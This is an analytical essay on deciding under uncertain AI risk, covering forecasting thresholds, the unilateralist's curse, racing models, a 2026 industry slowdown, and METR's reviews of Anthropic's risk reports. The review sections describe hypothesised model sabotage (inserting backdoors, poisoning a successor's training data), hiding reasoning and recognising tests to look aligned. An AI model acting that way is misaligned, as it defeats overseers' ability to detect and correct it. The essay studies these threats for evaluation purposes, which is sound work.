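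They also argue on political grounds that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the restrictions. If advocates of restrictions can also claim an almost unlimited loss, the probability needed to justify action falls to almost zero and any restriction seems worthwhile, as in Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.

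Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts privately, so their argument doesn't apply to the precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves. It is a strong objection to government action, but it doesn't show that governments should act as if the risk were zero. Aryeh Englander replied on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that policies should hold up whether the risk is high or negligible. A government that rejects a precaution with a 4% threshold is acting as though the risk were below 4%, even if it never states an estimate.

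The thought experiment matters more when the probability threshold for taking a precaution is very low. If the threshold is 4%, the forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% offers the same advice as the one who is always right, but if it is 0.01%, that forecaster will recommend the precaution every time. The objection is therefore strongest against arguments for drastic action, which often combine an enormous loss with a small probability.

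Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because the logarithmic rule penalizes forecasters so severely for dismissing something that then happens. But they say in a note that the rule rewards reporting the average of the probabilities a forecaster considers possible. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10% should report 3.7%. This is well above the middle value of 1%, but it is the right figure to compare with a threshold because the expected loss depends on the average.

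Another reader of the essay raised a harder problem. Climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI has no such baseline, because companies have to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. It is therefore unclear what "the risk without precautions" means. This is a good reason to distrust a single figure for the risk from AI as a whole. The problem matters much less when a company is deciding on one safeguard for one model, because it can compare releasing the model with and without that safeguard.

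Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests replacing the single probability with two numbers, one for how far the evidence supports an outcome and one for how far it leaves the outcome possible. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. They know that at least one side has a star and at most four do, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls the belief, and at most 4/6, which he calls the plausibility. They might still estimate it at 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they have seen. Similarly, an expert who gives AI extinction a 25% chance might have strong evidence on both sides, with a belief and a plausibility of 25%, or might know almost nothing, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

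Knowing which would be useful, because the second expert could learn a lot from more research. But a company with a 4% threshold can't decide what to do from a range of 0.1% to 99.7%. It needs a rule for choosing within the range, and then it is again arguing about something very like a probability.

A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, partly defends their position. Science and the courts both exclude some good evidence so that people with different biases can agree on what is left. This makes them slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. But the writer expects that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful rules for AI. Governments may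 not have eighty years to wait on AI, but the writer hopes that because AI is advancing so quickly, evidence about its dangers will build up quickly as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is strict enough to rule out ordinary insurance. A safeguard worth adopting once the probability of extinction passes a threshold of 0.1% would be a waste if the risk were negligible, yet the median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament should both want it. Restrictions on openly released AI models, which Narayanan and Kapoor particularly oppose, are a harder case. The losses would be large and fall mostly on people who would have benefited from the models. The threshold could therefore easily lie between the two groups' median estimates, and a government would have to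 decide which to believe.

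## When several developers decide separately

A developer can weigh its own costs and losses correctly and still belong to a group that decides badly. The least cautious of several companies may determine whether a dangerous model gets out, and one company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals carry on.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers have built similar models, and each must decide whether to publish its model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone could then copy). Publishing any of these models' weights would be dangerous, but each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. If each developer's chance of error stays at 10%, the chance that at least one publishes rises to 65% with ten developers and 88% with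 twenty.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2016, named this problem. When any one of several parties can take an act alone, the group will take it too often, because the most mistaken party decides. Greed plays no part in the argument, since every party in their model wants what is best for everyone. The act has a true value *v*, which is negative if it does harm. Each party sees *v* plus a random error, and acts if the total is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one of *n* parties acts is

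1 − *F*(−*v*)ⁿ

In the example, *F*(−*v*) is 0.9 and *n* is 5. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner has probably paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

The model fits irreversible acts that only one party needs to take, such as publishing an AI system's weights. It fits selling access to a system less well, because the company can withdraw access and each company's release adds a separate risk.

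The 41% also depends on the mistakes being independent, which is unlikely for companies that run similar tests and read the same research. Suppose that with probability *r* the five companies share a single judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two companies' mistakes is then *r*.

| Correlation *r* | At least one company wrongly judges it safe | A majority wrongly judges it safe |
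| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Shared error makes the curse milder, because there are fewer separate chances to go wrong. But it also makes majority voting, one of the main remedies, much less reliable.

### Four remedies and their problems

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages parties from acting alone. They discuss several ways to follow it.

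The parties can share their evidence before anyone acts, which should make every judgement more accurate. Companies often don't want to, because evidence about what a model can do is commercially valuable. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, saying the evidence could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Discussion can also lead to herding.

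Voting works very well if mistakes are independent, as the table shows. But a company might vote against a rival's release for commercial reasons, and someone has to make the outvoted companies comply. Letting any company veto a release reverses the curse, because one company's mistake can then block a safe release. If each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe release dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it.

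A party can also defer to the group's prevailing view, or to existing laws and norms. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support such deference, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede as much. People now admire many dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted to stop them. This is a serious objection, but people tend to remember the dissidents who were right, which makes dissidents look more reliable than they were, as it does forecasters. Most of the admired dissidents also did things that others could have reversed, which isn't true of releasing a pathogen or a model's weights.

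The last remedy is for each company to ask whether it would still act if it knew that nobody else had, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. Companies can do this without meeting or disclosing anything. Suppose safe and dangerous releases are equally common, and each of five companies independently misjudges either kind 10% of the time. A company that judges a release safe should be 90% confident that it is. If the company learned that the other four had all judged the release dangerous, its confidence should fall to about 0.1%.

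But the others may be holding back only because they follow the same rule. If all five apply it strictly, nobody ever releases anything, even when all of them think it is safe, and their inaction is no longer evidence of danger. The best common policy is between following the rule strictly and ignoring it. If releasing a dangerous model is exactly as bad as withholding a safe one, each company that judges a release safe should go ahead about half the time. The chance that a dangerous model gets out then falls from 41% to 23%, while the chance that a safe one gets out falls from almost 100% to 95%. Real companies wouldn't decide at random, but they could get a similar effect by demanding stronger evidence of safety than they would if they were alone. If releasing a dangerous model is much worse than withholding a safe one, they should demand even stronger evidence.

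### Why caution is harder to carry out alone

A company that thinks a release is safe can go ahead even if most of the others doubt it, but a company that thinks a release is dangerous when most of the others don't can only withhold its own model. If four of the five publish their weights, the fifth achieves almost nothing by holding back, unless each release carries a separate risk, in which case it removes only its own share.

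This raises the action threshold, which depends on how much of the loss a precaution prevents. If stopping alone would prevent 5% of the expected loss, the threshold is twenty times as high as it would be if stopping prevented all of it. A company can therefore sincerely think the risk is high and keep building. But every company can use this argument, and if they all do, none of them stops, even when all would prefer that everyone did.

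### Racing between developers

In the unilateralist's curse, the parties share a goal but disagree about the facts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models nearly the opposite case, in which teams agree about the danger but each wants to build AI first.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team avoids disaster with probability *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to do so itself, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

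Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. On a scale where winning safely is worth 1 and disaster 0, overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will therefore cut corners to win if *es* is greater than *d*, so the most safety the leader can afford is

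*s* = *d* / *e*

With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, the greater the danger, because a team that finds it is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety could put it ahead. Sharing evidence is a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but it can increase the danger in a race. Companies could try to share only what they know about dangers, but that is hard when the evidence of danger is that a company's research is speeding up, as it was in METR's report.

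*AI race* points out that the model applies to any technology where the first team to succeed gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can go faster by relaxing their precautions. The model assumes that teams choose once, can't make binding agreements and know exactly how much risk they are taking. AI companies in 2026 fit these assumptions only partly. Several of them sell AI systems of similar quality at the same time, they can react to each other every few months, and they disagree widely about the risk. The model is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the chance of disaster than for estimating that chance.

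### The attempt to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of every leading US AI company signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan report more than 1,300 signatures. They interpret the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that being able to slow down is a good response. The signatories weren't asking for an immediate slowdown, so even someone who gives their view of the risk fairly little weight could support their request. Fist and Khan recommend preparations that would have little downside if the danger proves exaggerated.

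On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They also needed help from governments, which were less keen. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

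On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

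Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait, initially for 60 to 90 days. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block training or release when safety hasn't kept up with capability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants the rules to be compulsory because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, which is the same concern as the unilateralist's curse.

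### What the delay achieves

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimated the effects with a model of AI progress (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Measure | Median postponement |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
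| A 60–90 day wait, required from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |

The six weeks shrink to a delay of two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, and warns that the estimates for the 60–90 day wait are very uncertain. These estimates also assume, generously, that the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

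Even if the estimate of 2–3 days is exactly right, it measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive and leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If Anthropic uses the delay to make its next model harder to steal and better aligned, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. The company may also learn how long its safety work takes, which would help whoever sets the length of a compulsory delay.

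The delay could also set a precedent. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies pull others along. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. On Lifland's figures, a compulsory 60–90 day wait would postpone the automation of AI research by about 60 days. If Anthropic's example made such a law five percentage points more likely, that would add three days on average, so the precedent wouldn't have to be very influential to matter more than the delay itself. Lifland's group also values such signals. It wants to pause AI research partly to show China that the United States is serious.

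Nobody knows whether five points is realistic, and a company could defend almost any gesture this way. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *AI leaders beg* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. But the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and OpenAI's leaders answered the second essay within hours by proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. This is some evidence that companies respond to each other, though so far mostly in words.

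The delay could be less valuable if it strengthens a less careful rival's position, or if a small voluntary step reduces the pressure for a compulsory one.

### Critics of acting alone and of acting together

Outsiders can't check that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it alone decides when the work is finished. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Because a false statement to investors would have carried legal risk, Tech Trenches believes the delay is real, but it is not convinced that Anthropic gave up much by delaying.

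A delay that hurt Anthropic would have been a more convincing signal, but the company's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, though, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Tech Trenches is even less impressed by Anthropic's pledge in June to slow down if every rival did the same, since one of them never will. Conditional pledges are a sensible answer to the asymmetry, because a developer loses nothing by making one if the others carry on, and the pledge takes effect when joint action becomes possible. But requiring everyone to join gives each rival a veto. A pledge to slow down once companies with, say, 80% of the computing power have agreed would be harder to escape.

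Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries didn't lead him to delay his company's stock market listing. Amodei compares independent monitoring to bank supervision, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, by contrast calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. The plan partly answers this objection by covering only frontier companies, although companies would still argue about which of them count as frontier.

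In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards both superintelligence and better safety. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei has called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. If he would support a universal pause, he disagrees with the AI Futures Project mostly about whether other countries would cooperate. Otherwise, they disagree about how great the danger is or how much the benefits of AI are worth. Any developer that says it can't stop alone could usefully answer the same question.

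### When a warning is a unilateral act

Publishing a warning can have the same structure as a reckless release, even though it looks cautious. Anyone who has the information can publish it, nobody can take it back, and other people bear most of the harm. Schubert (2022) notes that the standard examples of the unilateralist's curse include leaking information about weapons technologies. Suppose twenty people know something that should stay secret, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the public needs to know. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one publishes.

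Sharing the evidence behind a risk estimate is usually more dangerous than sharing the estimate itself. "I put the risk at 10%" gives terrorists and competitors nothing they can use, but a demonstration of how a model helped to design a pathogen might help them. Yet a warning is hard to assess without its evidence. After Anthropic redacted METR's report, one sceptic complained that it was "missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate badly needed more concrete evidence.

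Publishing is easier to justify when defenders can use the information sooner than attackers can. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so it gave criminals little immediate help. VandeHei and Allen report that it alarmed cryptographers so much that an emergency review group formed.

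Even a bare estimate can do harm. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, said in November that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Mother Jones describes the idea of a government falling so soon as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover. If nothing happens by May, many people will remember the estimate as a false alarm, even though that wouldn't refute a "reasonable chance", and they may take the next warning less seriously. Warnings about how powerful AI will soon be can also persuade governments that the AI race is worth winning.

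Someone deciding whether to warn about a risk should ask why others with the same evidence have said nothing. They may think publishing would do harm, but they may also fear for their reputations or jobs, so their silence is weaker evidence of harm than other companies' refusal to release a model. The person can ask some of them in confidence whether they doubt the evidence or object to publishing it. If they object only to the technical details, the person can publish the risk estimate without them.

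## How outside evaluators have disagreed with AI developers

Outside evaluators often have to publish an estimate without the supporting details, because those belong to the company they are evaluating. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trial with open-source developers, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In its first three reviews, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but criticized the evidence. In November 2026, it published its own longer assessment and a review in which it said that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI research was speeding up.

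A reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it, and readers who look only at the final verdict will miss this.

### The first review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as putting a backdoor into code or poisoning the data used to train its successor. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that lasted across conversations.

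In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It accepted one of Anthropic's three claims and "mostly" accepted the other two. Their main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with a deceptive motive would have to work out how to conceal it, and that signs of this would appear in the reasoning the model writes before answering. METR replied that concealment might not need written reasoning. Training could teach a model to leave such thoughts out, especially if it had penalised them. A model might also learn to recognise tests without written reasoning, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less informative than the company claimed.

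These objections lowered METR's confidence only slightly, because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models gave little reason to expect such behaviour. But an argument that relies on a model's limitations gets weaker as models improve, even if nobody finds a new flaw in it.

METR's published review shows only part of its disagreement with Anthropic. An earlier version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final one lists nine minor and three significant. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points by then. For example, it first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A short list of objections therefore doesn't show that the reviewer was lenient, since the developer may have resolved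 others before publication.

METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It planned to check the company's written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. If each employee had a one in five chance of knowing about a false answer and mentioning it, one interview would miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten would miss it about 11% of the time. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective training compute from earlier models to Opus 4.

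### Right conclusion, weak evidence

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions (METR, 2026).

The main disagreement this time was about how likely Anthropic's alignment tests were to catch a misaligned model. METR knew the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so the tests could have missed other behaviour too. METR also thought the results might look too good because the model could tell when it was being tested.

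METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to consider that evidence in March, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model. No developer will have such evidence when deciding whether to release a new model, and there may never be any for a model that stays inside the company.

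METR's review in May was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report where the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was not very informative, because it had a small sample and coarse answer options, and because earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of it.

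METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research in some important field (the numbers here are invented). The developer publishes a weak survey with reassuring answers, which are 1.2 times as likely if the model can't do this as if it can. That lowers the chance to 8.5%. An evaluator then runs independent tests, and the results are ten times as likely if the model can't do it, which lowers the chance to 0.9%. Both the developer and the evaluator can say that the risk is low, but nearly all the reassurance came from the evaluator's tests. If the developer publishes the same kind of survey for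 its next model and nobody runs the tests, readers should be much less reassured.

In both of these reviews, METR published one document on the report it first received and another on a revised version, and recommended that people read the first document. Publishing both preserves METR's judgement of Anthropic's original work, much as a Delphi study keeps the answers experts gave before they saw anyone else's.

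### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its assessment came out on 5 November. According to the METR summary that uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a clear acceleration would have been surprising. Research tends to get harder as the easier improvements run out, and progress depends on computing power, which companies can expand only so fast.

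Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it saw, including test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, headcounts, computing budgets, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on topics agreed with Anthropic beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive subjects. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI research met the METR team frequently. In a few cases Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share. METR worked entirely from records and conversations. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

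METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a computer can grade. Several numbers circulated after the report came out, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement of the current rate of improvement, compared with the earlier rate |
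| 1.3 to 3 | Rates that would not have surprised METR |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with growth before |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same comparison under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are |
| About 12 | How many times more productive staff said the best internal model made them |

The benchmark figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Brinsa explains that the figure's 95% interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions behind the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 fitted the data about equally well.

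Unreleased models made a large difference to the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single leap and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. That is much harder to argue once the newer internal models are included. Outsiders who had only the public scores could therefore have reached the wrong answer even if they reasoned well.

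The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which the company's staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The figure is still consistent with a doubling, because AI speeds up only part of a research project. If half of a project's time goes to writing code and setting up experiments, and the other half to waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, making the first half 12 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.85 times faster.

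### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's speed-up didn't come from expanding its training compute faster than before. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR subjectively estimated that about 80% of the speed-up in October came from using AI in research. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

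Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Most of AI's contribution still came from helping human researchers, but staff described early signs of models doing more on their own. METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

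The evaluators also disagreed among themselves. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project thought the figure was "about twice". Thomas Kwa, who published a separate estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, warned that others at METR disagreed with it. A range of 1.3 to 3 could mean that everyone was equally unsure, or that a few people firmly believed the low figure and others the high one. Readers would learn more from a list of each person's estimate, even without names.

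The strongest objection Rodriguez found to the benchmark evidence came from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4 after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, but were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

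Shlegeris's reply is fair to METR, but it doesn't help readers judge whether Ord is right. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't check whether that evidence would have changed Ord's mind too. Given only the public evidence, 1.4 is a reasonable estimate, and it falls within the range that wouldn't have surprised METR.

Another objection is that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, which would make its recent growth look more impressive than it was. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to find a problem with METR's result, but was convinced by it after testing it against public data.

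METR also pointed out that its figure could be too low. Scores on mathematics tests haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI has solved problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades. For open-ended work, the doubling could be an overestimate or an underestimate.

### The August report in public and in private

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic said about automated research in its August risk report. METR's *Updates* page also lists an October review of the part of that report about misalignment in high-stakes settings.

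In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added, however, that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

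METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press story published by NDTV.

The public wording was true of 1.97, but it would have been equally true of 1.2. The difference mattered because a doubling was the threshold in Anthropic's own policy. If the best estimate were 1.95 and the typical error 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above two would be about 43%, or somewhat less if the estimate was more likely to be too high. Someone who read only the public report could easily have thought the threshold was a long way off, when the private report showed that Anthropic might already have reached it.

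The two sides may also have been measuring different things. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. METR's November figure compares the total rate of progress with the rate in an earlier period. Suppose the total rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would still have risen to 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies the rate by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. By Anthropic's measure, AI was not doubling the speed of research even in October.

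But Anthropic's threshold depends on the total rate of progress, so readers needed the total figure to know how close the company was to the threshold.

The report was also out of date. Mowshowitz notes that it covered events only up to 15 July, and METR's review of the section on automated research appeared 16 weeks after that. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it now makes as much progress in 16 weeks as it used to make in about 32. The private figures may have been close to accurate in July and too low by November, without anyone having made a mistake.

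Anthropic also had a Claude model review part of the August report, which took 24 minutes, and published the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude began by noting its conflict of interest in judging an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but said that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued for and against a decision to raise the risk rating.

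A single risk rating had hidden a disagreement among the company's own experts, which a Claude model disclosed. The model was hardly an independent reviewer, but its disclosure would help even readers who gave no weight to its opinion of the report.

### What redaction does

The terms of the November assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

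METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit everything together. Because the evidence was ambiguous, readers have to trust METR's judgement about what it meant as well as its honesty in reporting it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on that judgement far more than would be ideal.

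When the evidence behind a verdict is redacted, readers can't judge its strength for themselves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled, and believes that an evaluator like METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. If the evaluator reports a doubling, the reader should raise their estimate to 50%. If they could see the evidence, they might find it 20 times as likely with a doubling as without one, and raise their estimate to 83%. Or they might find it only 1.5 times as likely, and raise their estimate to just 27%. With the evidence redacted, they have to stop at 50% in either case.

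Redaction also makes expert opinion harder to weigh. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, said after the report that he had been seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up research this year. Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Many people Rodriguez trusts also changed their minds. But if they did so because of METR's verdict, they all share any mistakes METR made. A survey of experts taken after the report would partly count the same hidden evidence repeatedly. Tadepalli's check adds more than another endorsement would, because it used data independent of METR's redacted evidence.

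Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended Anthropic's redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

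The worry about a roadmap is serious, since information about capabilities can intensify a race. But the commercial reason would lead Anthropic to hide the same passages even if they posed no danger. An outsider can't tell which reason applied to which passage, or whether a vaguer version would have been safe to publish. Claude made a similar complaint about the August report, in which Anthropic had redacted one incident in full. Claude thought this incident was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and that the company could have published an abstracted version.

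A reviewer who has read the redacted passages can judge whether the redactions were justified. METR did this in October 2025, when Anthropic asked it to assess the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance they struck and whether they mattered to any disagreement. METR found them fairly small and reasonable. It also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about how the company had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between models. In November 2026, according to Brinsa, METR reported Anthropic's reasons for the redactions without endorsing them.

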